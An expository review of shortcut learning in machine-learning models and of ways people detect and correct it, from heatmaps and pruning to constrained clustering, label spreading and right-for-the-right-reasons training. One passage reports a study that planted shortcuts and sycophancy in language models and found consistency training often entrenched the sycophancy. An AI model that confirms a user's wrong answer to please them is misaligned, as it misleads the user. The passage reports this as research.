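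Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, but not the blur. The scores for ordinary concepts such as finger joints did not reveal a problem. Influence functions rank the training images that most affected a prediction. They can expose the tag if the developer starts from an image that has one and notices that the top-ranked images have it too.

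Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only one group was told that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table gives median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
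|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV decided against the spurious model. Explanations were of some use even without a warning, since people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the spurious model one point below the normal one. But their median rating of 3 means they were undecided, and an undecided developer may well release the model.

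### Why detection tends to confirm suspicions

To find the hospital tag with a heatmap, a developer has to pick an image that contains the tag and generate the heatmap for the class associated with it. With TCAV, she has to choose "hospital tag" as a concept to test. She will do this if she already suspects the tag. But if the model relies on a blurred background she hasn't considered, she won't test for it, and her results will include only the shortcuts she thought of.

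Heatmaps also raise false alarms by highlighting a tag even when the model ignores it. A developer who suspects the tag will therefore tend to see her suspicion confirmed whether or not she is right, and she might "correct" a model that had no such fault. Measuring the spurious score would help her avoid this mistake, because adding a tag to an image does not change a normal model's predictions much.

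People's expectations also affect how they interpret explanations. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with saliency maps, reports that people tend to infer that a model is right when its map highlights informative areas. They also don't always notice when a model has used a forbidden feature such as a caption. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) suggests the term "explanation confirmation bias" for when people judge an explanation by whether it highlights what they would have highlighted. For example, a heatmap that highlights the pond would reassure a birdwatcher who believes that water matters for identifying birds.

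Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than Adebayo's measures reveal. They objected that those measures are hard to interpret and can't be used to compare different types of explanation. In one check, pure-noise heatmaps scored 0.965 on known signal detection, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.0.

Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple images of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell the two kinds apart using explanations from the remaining 60 models. With heatmaps, its accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 on one dataset and 0.99 to 1.00 on the other, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On the second dataset it was nearly perfect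 even for images that had no planted signal and came from unaffected classes, where people could see nothing unusual.

So the information is there, at least for simple shapes. But the classifier had learned from dozens of models known to have that shortcut, and a developer who could supply those models would already know what to look for. The result is a reason to build better tools, but Adebayo's practical warning still applies.

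Researchers are trying to build such tools from a network's internal features. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts inside an image model are related and flags those the model relies on for a class even though they would rarely appear with it in an unbiased environment. The method needs no human inspection, but a person or another system must still specify what an unbiased environment would look like. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more cautious about current methods, noting that sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into simpler features, show promise on simple spurious features but often fail on data unlike the training set.

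### Shortcuts that the examples never trigger

A teacher can miss a shortcut if none of her examples triggers it, even when every explanation is accurate and she reads each one correctly. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) describes a model that another company trained on horse pictures that often carried a copyright tag. The user's pictures have no tags, so the model classifies them correctly and the heatmaps highlight the horses. The user approves everything, and after release the model labels a picture of a cat with a copyright tag as a horse.

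Their remedy is to weaken whatever the approved examples do not use. For each unit in the network, they average the square of its activation over those examples, written E[a²], and multiply the unit's output by

c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

where λ sets the strength of the pruning. With λ = 1, a horse-detecting unit with an average of 9 keeps 90% of its output. A tag-detecting unit that never fired keeps none. Real networks often spread a feature over many units, so a second version, PCA-EGEM, first finds patterns of units that vary together and prunes the patterns.

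Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive film reviews in a training set. When they added it to every test review, the original model's accuracy fell to 50%, which is no better than chance. After pruning with 2,000 reviews that lacked the sentence, the model scored 88.8%. Pruning also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.4% to 90.1%.

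Results on images were more mixed. Some pictures of one type of skin lesion contained coloured patches. Pruning raised accuracy on patched test images by more than ten percentage points but did not completely remove the model's dependence on the patches. Retraining on clean pictures barely helped, so leaving a shortcut out of new data does not remove it from a model. For the grey frames around mountain bikes, no method improved on the original model.

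The user also can't measure a shortcut she can't see, so she can't tell how much pruning is enough. Linhardt and colleagues suggest using the strongest pruning setting that lowers accuracy on the available data by no more than 1% to 5%.

Pruning reduces a model's use of features missing from the approved examples, including features the model needs. In a model that detected blond hair, pruning reduced the use of shirt collars as evidence against blondness, and the model then identified more blond men and blond people in neckties. However, it identified fewer blond people in hats or blurred photographs, where the hair was hard to see and weaker clues had helped. Pruning can also leave a spurious association in place. If the user overlooks the tag in her pictures, the tag-detecting unit fires and pruning largely preserves it.

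### When the system chooses the examples

In active learning, the system's choice of examples can hide its faults. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, call this narrative bias. The sequence of predictions and explanations forms a narrative that can make the model seem better than it is.

One example uses about 1,000 points on a plane. A hundred red points form 25 small clusters on a grid, and blue points fill the space between. After about ten labelled examples, the model has learned only a few red clusters and confidently labels the rest blue. A system that requests labels for its least certain cases will choose points at the edges of the clusters it has learned. The model soon labels these points correctly and gives sensible explanations, so the teacher, who never sees the clusters it has missed, concludes that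 it works everywhere.

In their remedy, explanatory guided learning, the teacher, rather than the model, chooses the examples. The system shows the teacher a global explanation, which in their prototype divides the data into ten regions, each with a typical example and the model's predicted label. The teacher looks for a region where the model seems wrong and supplies a counterexample from it. In their experiment, this method found the missing clusters and beat active learning by a wide margin. It also beat a version in which the teacher chose examples without seeing an explanation, because that teacher often picked red points from clusters the model had already learned.

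The experiment used a simulated teacher, which in the main runs chose the region with the most mistakes. Popordanoska and colleagues also simulated less perceptive teachers. The least perceptive chose regions at random, but still picked a misclassified point within each region. A real teacher has to recognise the mistake herself. If the birdwatcher believes that any bird on a pond is a water bird, a region labelled "birds on ponds: water bird" will look correct to her, and she will not correct it.

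## Correcting models trained with few labels or none

A model trained without labels can still learn a shortcut, and every classifier later built on it may inherit that shortcut. When there are few or no labels to correct, teachers can instead say which items or words belong together, label a handful of examples and let the software spread those labels to others, or rearrange the model's representation of the data. One such correction can change how the model treats hundreds of examples, whether or not the teacher is right.

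### Shortcuts in models that never saw a label

Many unsupervised image models turn each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and give similar lists to pictures they treat as similar. A developer can then train a small classifier on these lists using only a few labelled pictures. If the lists for the birdwatcher's photographs mostly record scenery, the classifier will have little other information to use.

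Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in models of this kind. Their medical example imitates the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of infected patients existed. They combined 2,597 COVID-free chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a collection on GitHub, 342 of which showed COVID-19. They then trained a classifier on representations from PubMedCLIP, a model that had learned from medical images and their captions.

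The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it misclassified ten of the 25 COVID-free ones (40%) as COVID-19. This problem was harder to see in the overall figures because the test set also contained 45 COVID-free NIH images, which lowered the false-positive rate to 14% (ten of 70).

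An ordinary heatmap explains a prediction, but PubMedCLIP by itself predicts no diagnosis. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore explained why it treats two images as similar. The similarity of images x and x′ is

y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′)

where Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the representation of x. Their method, BiLRP, applies layer-wise relevance propagation to both images and combines the results, which gives a set of links between patches of one image and patches of the other. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the strongest links joined pieces of text printed on the images. BiLRP doesn't require a record of where each image came from.

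General-purpose models had similar faults. CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the internet, matched garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. On pictures of fish, CLIP and two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people in the picture and hardly at all to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues measured the cost by changing the test pictures so that the logo or the person no longer helped to identify the class:

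| Model | Change to the test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Logo added to every truck | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Supervised model | Logo added to every truck | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| SimCLR | Only fish pictures with people | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | Only fish pictures with people | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised model | Only fish pictures with people | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Their industrial example was anomaly detection, in which a model learns from pictures of flawless products and gives a high score to anything unlike them. They built a simple detector, D2Neighbors, which measures how much a new picture differs, pixel by pixel, from the most similar training pictures. It had an average F1 score of 0.92 on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The F1 score combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct.

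Heatmaps showed that D2Neighbors mostly used the real defects, but also some of the empty background. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues added a step that converts each picture into coarse and fine patterns and back again. This leaves the anomaly score unchanged but lets them divide it among the patterns. The background's contribution came mainly from the finest patterns, which were noise. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths this noise away, the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. The noise had been raising every picture's anomaly score, and without it many defective products no longer scored high enough to trigger an alarm.

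### Why the learner gets the blame

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to inductive biases, the preferences built into a model and its training method, than to the data. SimCLR, for example, takes two different crops of each picture and learns to give them similar representations. If an angler stands in the middle, most crops will include part of the angler, so the model can succeed by recognising people. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, for which lettering and faces are good clues.

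These accounts are plausible, but the comparison between models doesn't isolate the cause, because CLIP also learned from different pictures than the other two. The factory experiment is better evidence, since the researchers changed the detector's distance formula while keeping the training pictures the same. Adding up absolute differences between pixels made the loss larger (a drop from 0.93 to 0.74), and adding up their fourth powers made it smaller (a drop from 0.91 to 0.83). If a defect changes one pixel by 1 and noise changes another by 0.1, the noise counts a tenth as much as the defect under absolute differences, a hundredth under squares and a ten-thousandth under fourth powers.

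Their repairs act on the unsupervised model itself. In CLIP, they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy on trucks with the added logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on the original pictures. For the factory detectors, they blurred each picture before scoring it. After the change in shrinking method, this raised the score of D2Neighbors from 0.80 to 0.93 and that of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, from 0.85 to 0.96.

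Repairing the shared model means developers don't have to repair every classifier built on it, including future ones. But the repair may remove a feature that other tasks need, and whoever makes it may not know about those tasks. For example, a CLIP model that ignores lettering suits someone sorting trucks, but probably not someone sorting street signs. Blurring could likewise hide a hairline scratch that another task needs to detect.

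### Saying which items belong together

A teacher who can't alter a model's layers can still tell it that its grouping of the data is wrong. One common grouping method, k-means, starts by choosing k items at random as cluster centres. It assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Applied to the birdwatcher's photographs, it might well produce a cluster of ponds and a cluster of woods.

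Wagstaff, Cardie and colleagues (2001), in *Constrained K-means Clustering with Background Knowledge*, let a teacher make two kinds of correction. A must-link constraint puts two items in the same cluster, and a cannot-link constraint keeps them apart. The birdwatcher could add a must-link between a duck on a pond and a duck on a lawn, and a cannot-link between the duck on the pond and a robin beside it. Their algorithm, COP-KMEANS, assigns each item to the nearest cluster it can join without breaking a constraint. If an item has no such cluster, the algorithm stops and returns nothing.

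Must-links form chains: if A must join B and B must join C, then A must join C. This saves the teacher work but also multiplies her mistakes. Suppose she has correctly linked ten ducks into one group and ten pheasants into another. A single wrong must-link between a duck and a pheasant forces all 100 duck–pheasant pairs together. If she had earlier said that any one of those ducks could not join any one of those pheasants, the contradiction would leave no legal cluster and the algorithm would fail, which would at least alert her. A mistake that agrees with everything else she has said raises no alarm. (The algorithm sometimes fails on correct constraints too, because an early assignment can leave a later item with nowhere to go.)

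Wagstaff and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated teacher, which picked random pairs of items and looked up whether their true labels matched. They measured accuracy as the share of all pairs that the algorithm correctly placed together or apart. They also measured it separately on items that no constraint affected, directly or through a chain:

| Dataset | Constraints | Accuracy without constraints | With constraints, all items | With constraints, unaffected items |
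|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases | 100 | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Mushrooms | 100 | 69% | 96% | 82% |
| Tic-tac-toe boards | 500 | 51% | 92% | 56% |

On the soybean data, the constraints improved the grouping of items the teacher had never mentioned. On tic-tac-toe, most of the gain came from the answers contained in the constraints, which alone accounted for 80% accuracy. Whether a board is a win depends on how its squares relate to one another, and a constraint that groups two boards together doesn't enable k-means to represent those relationships. A teacher who checked only the items she had corrected would think both models had learned equally well.

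A second test used constraints drawn from knowledge of the subject to find the lanes of a road from cars' GPS positions. Wagstaff and colleagues must-linked all the points from one car's pass along a stretch of road, unless it changed lanes, and cannot-linked points at least four metres apart across the road. Average accuracy over 20 stretches rose from 58.0% to 98.6%, although the constraints alone gave only 50.4%. Ordinary k-means favours compact, round clusters, which is wrong for lanes, and the constraints largely overcame this preference. An older algorithm that used only each car's distance from the centreline did slightly better, at 99.4%, but Wagstaff and colleagues expected it to struggle where lanes merge or split.

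Both rules are assumptions about driving. If a car changed lanes and nobody noted it, COP-KMEANS would still force all the car's points into one lane. Wagstaff and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge is often only a rule of thumb and suggest "soft" constraints, which the data could override.

### Correcting topics by linking words

Interactive topic models use soft constraints of this kind. A topic model reads a collection of documents and finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "film", "theater" and "director". It needs only the text and the number of topics to find, not labels. In *Interactive Topic Modeling* (Hu, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2014), users can say that certain words should or should not share a topic. The software then discards some of its earlier assignments of words to topics and estimates them again using the new preference, while keeping the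 topics the user was happy with.

In one example, a model found 20 topics in about 2,000 *New York Times* editorials from 1987 to 1996. One topic covered the Soviet Union, while another mixed post-Soviet Russia with elections elsewhere. Hu and colleagues linked nine words, including "soviet", "gorbachev", "russia" and "yeltsin". The updated model covered the Soviet Union and post-Soviet Russia in a single topic, whose leading words now included "moscow", although it was not one of the nine. The mixed topic became one about democratic movements in other countries, and the remaining 18 hardly changed.

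In the second example, the correction separated words. The NIH used a model with 700 topics to review the research it funds, and one topic combined the urinary system with the nervous system. Hu and colleagues told the model to keep "bladder" and "spinal cord" apart. "Bladder", "urinary" and "urinary tract" disappeared from the topic's leading words, and "injured" and "locomotor" appeared. "Urothelial", which refers to the lining of the urinary tract, remained.

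The original topic may not have been wrong. Spinal cord injuries often damage bladder control, so the two sets of words probably occurred together because scientists study the two problems together. The correction was right for the NIH's staff, who wanted to track the two systems separately, but it would have broken up a useful topic for someone looking for research on bladder problems after spinal injury. Without labels, the only test of the new topic was whether it matched what the experts had asked for, and a correction based on a misunderstanding could also pass that test.

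### Labelling words as well as documents

A teacher who can supply a few labels can attach them to features as well as to examples. In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) built DUALIST, a text-classification tool that accepts both kinds of label. A teacher sorting sports messages can label a whole message "hockey" or "baseball", and can also label the word "inning" as a sign of baseball.

DUALIST uses naive Bayes, a classifier that estimates how often each word occurs in each class and combines these estimates as if words occurred independently. Every word starts with an imaginary count of 1 in every class, so that no estimate is zero. Labelling a word adds 50 to its count in the chosen class. If the vocabulary has 1,000 words and the teacher has labelled only "inning", as a baseball word, its estimated frequency is 51/1,050 (4.9%) in baseball messages and 1/1,000 (0.1%) in hockey messages.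 Each occurrence of "inning" in a message therefore multiplies the odds in favour of baseball by about 49.

The tool then spreads this knowledge through the unlabelled messages in three steps:

1. It builds a first classifier from the word labels alone.
2. It uses that classifier to estimate a label for every unlabelled message.
3. It trains again on the teacher's labelled messages and these estimates together, giving each estimate a tenth of the weight of a real label.

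In tests, a simulated teacher supplied ten informative words per class and no labelled documents. Using the unlabelled text raised accuracy from 71.4% to 92.8% on messages about science and from 67.7% to 72.0% on film reviews. The first classifier uses only the labelled words, but the messages it sorts contain many others, such as "pitcher", which the model can learn in the second round of training. *DUALIST* (2011), Settles's announcement of the tool, reports that it often reached 90% of the best known accuracy after people had spent a few minutes labelling.

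On three of four datasets, adding 90 word labels helped much more than labelling 100 documents. On Reuters news articles, the added word labels did harm because the simulated teacher had to keep labelling after it had run out of good words. It marked "south" as a sign of company acquisitions and "proven" as a sign of gold. Settles doubts that a person would make such choices. That doubt is reasonable for "south", but if the birdwatcher used DUALIST to sort written descriptions of birds, she might readily label "pond" as a water-bird word.

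DUALIST might even suggest the association between "pond" and water birds. It lists candidate words under each class, ranked by how informative they are about the label, and calculates the ranking partly from its own estimates for unlabelled text. If the first classifier has already assigned most of the pond descriptions to water birds, "pond" will rank high under that class. The teacher's agreement would then look like independent support for the association, even though the software had proposed it.

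### How one label spreads to its neighbours

Label propagation is a simple example of this spreading. The software links each item to the items most like it, keeps the teacher's labels fixed, and repeatedly sets every other item's label value to the average of its neighbours' values until they settle.

Take eight photographs, numbered 0 to 7, that form a chain in which each one resembles only those next to it. The birdwatcher labels photograph 0 as a land bird (value 0) and photograph 7 as a water bird (value 1). Every photograph in between must end up halfway between its neighbours, so the values rise in equal steps of 1/7. The software counts anything above 1/2 as a water bird. Photograph 5, at 5/7, is therefore a water bird. Now she labels photograph 4 as a land bird:

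| Photograph | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before | 0 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 | 4/7 | 5/7 | 6/7 | 1 |
| Value after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Her label changes the class of photograph 4. It also changes the class of photograph 5, whose value is now a third of the way from photograph 4's (0) to photograph 7's (1). This one label corrects two errors if both photographs show pheasants, but creates two if both show ducks. If she then checks her work by looking at photograph 5, the model's prediction matches the label she gave photograph 4, but only because of that label. If she recognises a duck in photograph 5 and labels it correctly, photograph 6 rises to 1, but photograph 4 stays wrong until she changes it herself.

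The result also depends on how the software measures similarity. If it used PubMedCLIP's representations, it could count X-rays as similar because they have similar lettering. A doctor's correction to one of them would then spread to others with the same lettering, whatever the lungs looked like.

### Moving points by hand

A teacher could also try to change which items count as neighbours. *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that displays a model's representation as a scatter plot, with one dot per example and one colour per class. The user pauses training and drags single dots or whole classes to where she thinks they belong. Unlike the other models in this section, these are trained with a full set of labels, but the user corrects the representation rather than the labels.

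The user's arrangement of the dots affects the model only through training. The software measures where the centre of each class lies, how tightly its dots cluster and how far apart the classes are. Training then minimises a combination of the ordinary classification error, the mismatch with the user's arrangement and a small term that keeps the plot's scale steady.

Fourteen people used the tool on two models, one for small photographs in ten classes and one for movement data from wearable sensors. Each person could intervene four times. The best runs beat ordinary training by 1.6 percentage points on the photographs, reaching 87.3%, and by 2.2 points on the sensor data, reaching 75%. Picking the best of several runs overstates the method's benefit, but Geissler and colleagues report that even the worst runs beat ordinary training.

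It is less clear how much of the gain came from human knowledge. Most participants tightened the clusters and moved them apart. A program could do this without any information about what the classes represent, but the study did not include such a program for comparison. Participants also saw the model's validation score after each round and could adjust their strategy to it. Some pulled similar classes apart, while others grouped the animals on one side and the vehicles on the other. One participant tried the opposite of an earlier approach to see what would happen.

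Dragging dots is also an imprecise way to remove a shortcut, because it specifies how far apart the classes should be but not which feature should separate them. One participant moved the aeroplanes away from the birds, two classes that often share a background of sky. The model could separate them by wings and beaks, or by some accidental difference between the two sets of photographs. Geissler and colleagues warn that users sometimes imposed their own idea of how the data should look. Participants rated the statement "The system biased me" at only 23 out of 100 on average, but that rating concerns the tool's influence on them, not their influence on the model.

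### Training on the model's own guesses

Pseudo-labelling, a common way to train with few labels, leaves the person out of most of the process. A model trained on the labelled examples guesses labels for the unlabelled ones, and training continues as though those guesses were correct. DUALIST does this cautiously: it guesses only once and gives each guess a tenth of the weight of a real label. At that weight, the guesses for 1,000 unlabelled texts still count as much as 100 real labels.

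Suppose the birdwatcher labels 20 photographs, all with matching backgrounds, and adds 1,000 unlabelled ones that include 50 ducks on lawns. Her first model relies on the background, so it labels all 50 ducks "land bird". With correct labels, those photographs could have exposed the shortcut. Training on the wrong labels reinforces it, and the next model will make the same mistake with more confidence. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Keeping only the model's confident predictions is a standard precaution against random errors, but these errors may well be confident ones. If she corrects one duck, the other 49 wrong labels will outweigh her correction unless the software discards the old predictions and makes new ones.

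An experiment with language models shows that the outcome is less predictable than this reasoning implies. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to give consistent answers across different samples or wordings of a prompt. Most of these methods use the model's own answers as labels. They planted a shortcut by training models to rate restaurant reviews on data where every positive review mentioned "ambiance" and no negative review did. They then applied consistency training and tested the models on reviews where this association was reversed. Before consistency training, the models followed the shortcut on about 40% of these reviews.

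Reliance on "ambiance" fell in half of the 173 runs, which is what chance would produce. The average hides some differences:

| Method | Runs | Runs in which reliance fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple self-training on one answer per prompt | 20 | 40% | +1.2 points |
| Matching internal activity across prompts (ACT) | 20 | 30% | +9.5 points |
| Matching answers across prompts (BCT) | 20 | 70% | −13.2 points |
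| Methods that generate labels, largest models only | 10 | 90% | −25.5 points |

ACT and BCT use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without, so someone has to decide in advance which cues are misleading. Neither result is statistically significant. BCT's apparent benefit may also reflect general damage to the models, which afterwards scored about 26% on a four-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. The striking result for the largest models comes from only two related models, with one run per method.

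The same training usually made sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani had also trained models to confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, and this tendency grew in about three quarters of 174 runs. They suggest that consistency training reinforces faults that stay the same however the prompt is phrased, and weakens erratic ones. The sycophantic answers were already consistent with one another because they followed a rigid pattern of praise and agreement.

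They also prove that generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score strengthens the fault if high-scoring answers show it more often than low-scoring ones, and weakens it if they show it less often. In most of their measurements the score had little relation to the fault, so selection couldn't explain the main effects. They think the general shift in style that comes from training on generated answers matters more.

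The neutral result for "ambiance" doesn't show that self-training is a safe way to remove shortcuts. The way the researchers divided the dataset suggests that the reviews used for self-labelling contained the same planted association as the original training data. If so, those reviews couldn't expose the shortcut, just as the birdwatcher's 100 matching photographs couldn't.

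## Telling a model which parts of an input to ignore

The birdwatcher can mark the water in each photograph and tell her model to ignore it. Adding more photographs with matching backgrounds won't stop the model from using the water. In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), the system picks an example and shows the teacher its prediction with an explanation. If both are right, she does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, she corrects the label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights the water, she marks the water as irrelevant.

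A user's marks on a photograph can change the model in two main ways. The software can penalize the model during training for sensitivity to the marked region, or it can add copies of the photograph to the training set with that region altered.

### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, record the teacher's marks in a mask, A. For each example, Aⱼ is 1 if feature j (a pixel, say) is irrelevant and 0 if it isn't. Training then minimises

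L = Σₙ [ −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼ · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₖ)/∂xⱼ)² ] + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where the square brackets hold the costs for one example, n.

- **Prediction error.** The label yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. A probability of 0.9 for the right answer costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30.
- **Right reasons.** The derivative is the input gradient, which the simplest heatmaps show, taken here for the model's log-probabilities. Multiplying by Aⱼ removes every feature that the teacher left unmarked, so only sensitivity inside the marked region adds to the cost.
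- **Weight regularisation.** This is the usual penalty on large weights, θᵢ.

Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones. A model that is confident in its answer may have small gradients even for the features it relies on, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to set because tuning it on held-out data with the same shortcut tends to select too weak a penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty term is about as large as the prediction error. Missing this target by a factor of ten made little difference in their test. A much stronger penalty outweighed the prediction error and reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing.

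One test of the method used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square depends on the digit, and in the test images it is random. The network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. Masking the squares brought the score back to the level for ordinary digits.

In another test, two rules fitted small coloured images equally well, one about the corners and one about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule until Ross and colleagues masked the corners, and then it learned the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty masks were enough if every batch of training examples included some with masks.

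A teacher who doesn't know what to mask can use a variant that trains a model, masks the parts of the input with the largest gradients, and trains again, then choose among the resulting models. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the ordinary score.

### CAIPI: copies with the marked part changed

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced a method that works on the training data and leaves the loss alone. They called it CAIPI, after the caipirinha, because it uses an explanation method called LIME. LIME varies parts of an input, such as words or patches of an image, and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. CAIPI repeats these steps:

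1. The system selects an unlabelled example, predicts its label and explains the prediction.
2. The teacher corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, she marks that part.
3. For each marked part, the software makes several copies of the example, changes that part and keeps the label.
4. The software adds the example and its copies, called counterexamples, to the training set and retrains the model.

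The loop ends when the model is good enough or the budget runs out. Teso and Kersting suggest replacing the marked part with random values, a fixed alternative, or the same part of another training example from the same class. The last option would not help the birdwatcher, because every other water bird in her collection is also on water and the replacement background would be water too.

On fashion pictures with decoy squares, a network without corrections scored 48%. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and three or five raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. A simulated teacher marked every square correctly.

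Counterexamples can steer a model only towards a rule it can learn well. In a test on the coloured images, they had a clear effect on a classifier that favours a few features, but little effect on one that tends to spread its weight over many.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose every training point is either (1, 2), labeled +1, or (−1, −2), labeled −1. The first number is a core feature and the second is a shortcut feature. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the total. A maximum-margin classifier chooses the weights that put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training point. Here those weights are proportional to (1, 2).

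If the shortcut is reversed, as in the input (1, −2) with true label +1, the score is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so the classifier gets it wrong.

| Teacher's mask | Weights | Training points correct | Distance from boundary | Score for (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 2 of 2 | 2.24 | −3 (wrong) |
| Second feature | (1, 0) | 2 of 2 | 1 | +1 (right) |
| First feature, by mistake | (0, 1) | 2 of 2 | 2 | −2 (wrong) |

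If the teacher masks the core feature by mistake, the model relies entirely on the shortcut. She can't detect this from the training data, because all three models classify both points correctly. The mistaken mask also leaves the training points further from the boundary than the correct mask does, so a teacher who judged her corrections by the model's confidence would choose the wrong mask.

The table assumes that the mask removes a feature completely, but a penalty may only reduce its weight. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to a feature is that feature's weight. Suppose training minimises w₁² + w₂² + λw₂², where λw₂² is the penalty, while keeping the training points on the right side with a score of at least 1. Then w₂/w₁ = 2/(1 + λ), and the score for (1, −2) is proportional to 1 − 4/(1 + λ). This is −3 without the penalty and −1 with λ = 1, which still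 gives the wrong answer. The prediction is correct only when λ exceeds 3.

Counterexamples can also fail to remove a shortcut if they change it too little. Copies of the form y × (1, −2) produce weights of exactly (1, 0). Copies of the form y × (1, 1), which change the shortcut less, produce weights proportional to (1, 1), and the reversed case still scores −1.

Both methods treat the marked feature as worthless. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, point out that CAIPI pushes a feature's weight towards zero, which is right only if its true weight is zero. In their method, the teacher states how much the feature should have contributed. If a feature should add 2 to a prediction of 10, the software makes a copy with that feature at a baseline value and gives it a target of 8. If the feature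 should add zero, the copy is the same as in CAIPI. This allows for features that are weak evidence, but the teacher has to supply a number, which most people would find harder than marking the feature.

### The sugar beet study

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tried XIL on a real scientific problem, detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet. They had 2,410 images of leaf discs, 504 from healthy plants and 1,906 from plants they had infected. About half of the infected samples had visible spots. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient jelly. A hyperspectral camera recorded many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light, and the researchers made ordinary colour images from three of those wavelengths.

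A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, which seemed too good for such a hard task. The researchers checked it with Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from a late layer of an image network. The network was recognising infected samples by the agar under them, which reflected light differently, and was largely ignoring the spots.

A plant physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers therefore masked everything outside the leaf in every image and retrained the networks with the right-reasons loss, applying the penalty to the layer that Grad-CAM uses. They had no test images without the agar, so they replaced the background with a constant value:

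| Test images | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, average background value | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, average value of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

The drop from 99% to 95% does not count against the correction, because using the agar still improves accuracy on the original test images. In the third row, the uncorrected network does no better than chance. But the corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, although its heatmaps highlighted only the leaf. A network that ignored the background should have lost nothing, so the corrected network probably still relied on the background to some extent.

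The researchers chose the penalty strength by looking at the heatmaps, which the penalty is designed to improve. On the colour images they tried strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, and none gave acceptable heatmaps in all five training runs. The corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range. The colour images lack these wavelengths, so the colour network had less information to use in place of the agar.

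Schramowski and colleagues also surveyed 106 people about trust. Participants knew that an image of nine black or white squares was positive if both top corners were white. They watched a supposed learner classify 30 images, with its accuracy rising to 100% over the last ten. One group saw no explanations, another saw explanations that settled on the right rule, and a third saw explanations that settled on a wrong one. The third group trusted the system significantly less than the other two, and its trust did not rise significantly as accuracy improved. Final trust was not significantly higher with right explanations than with none.

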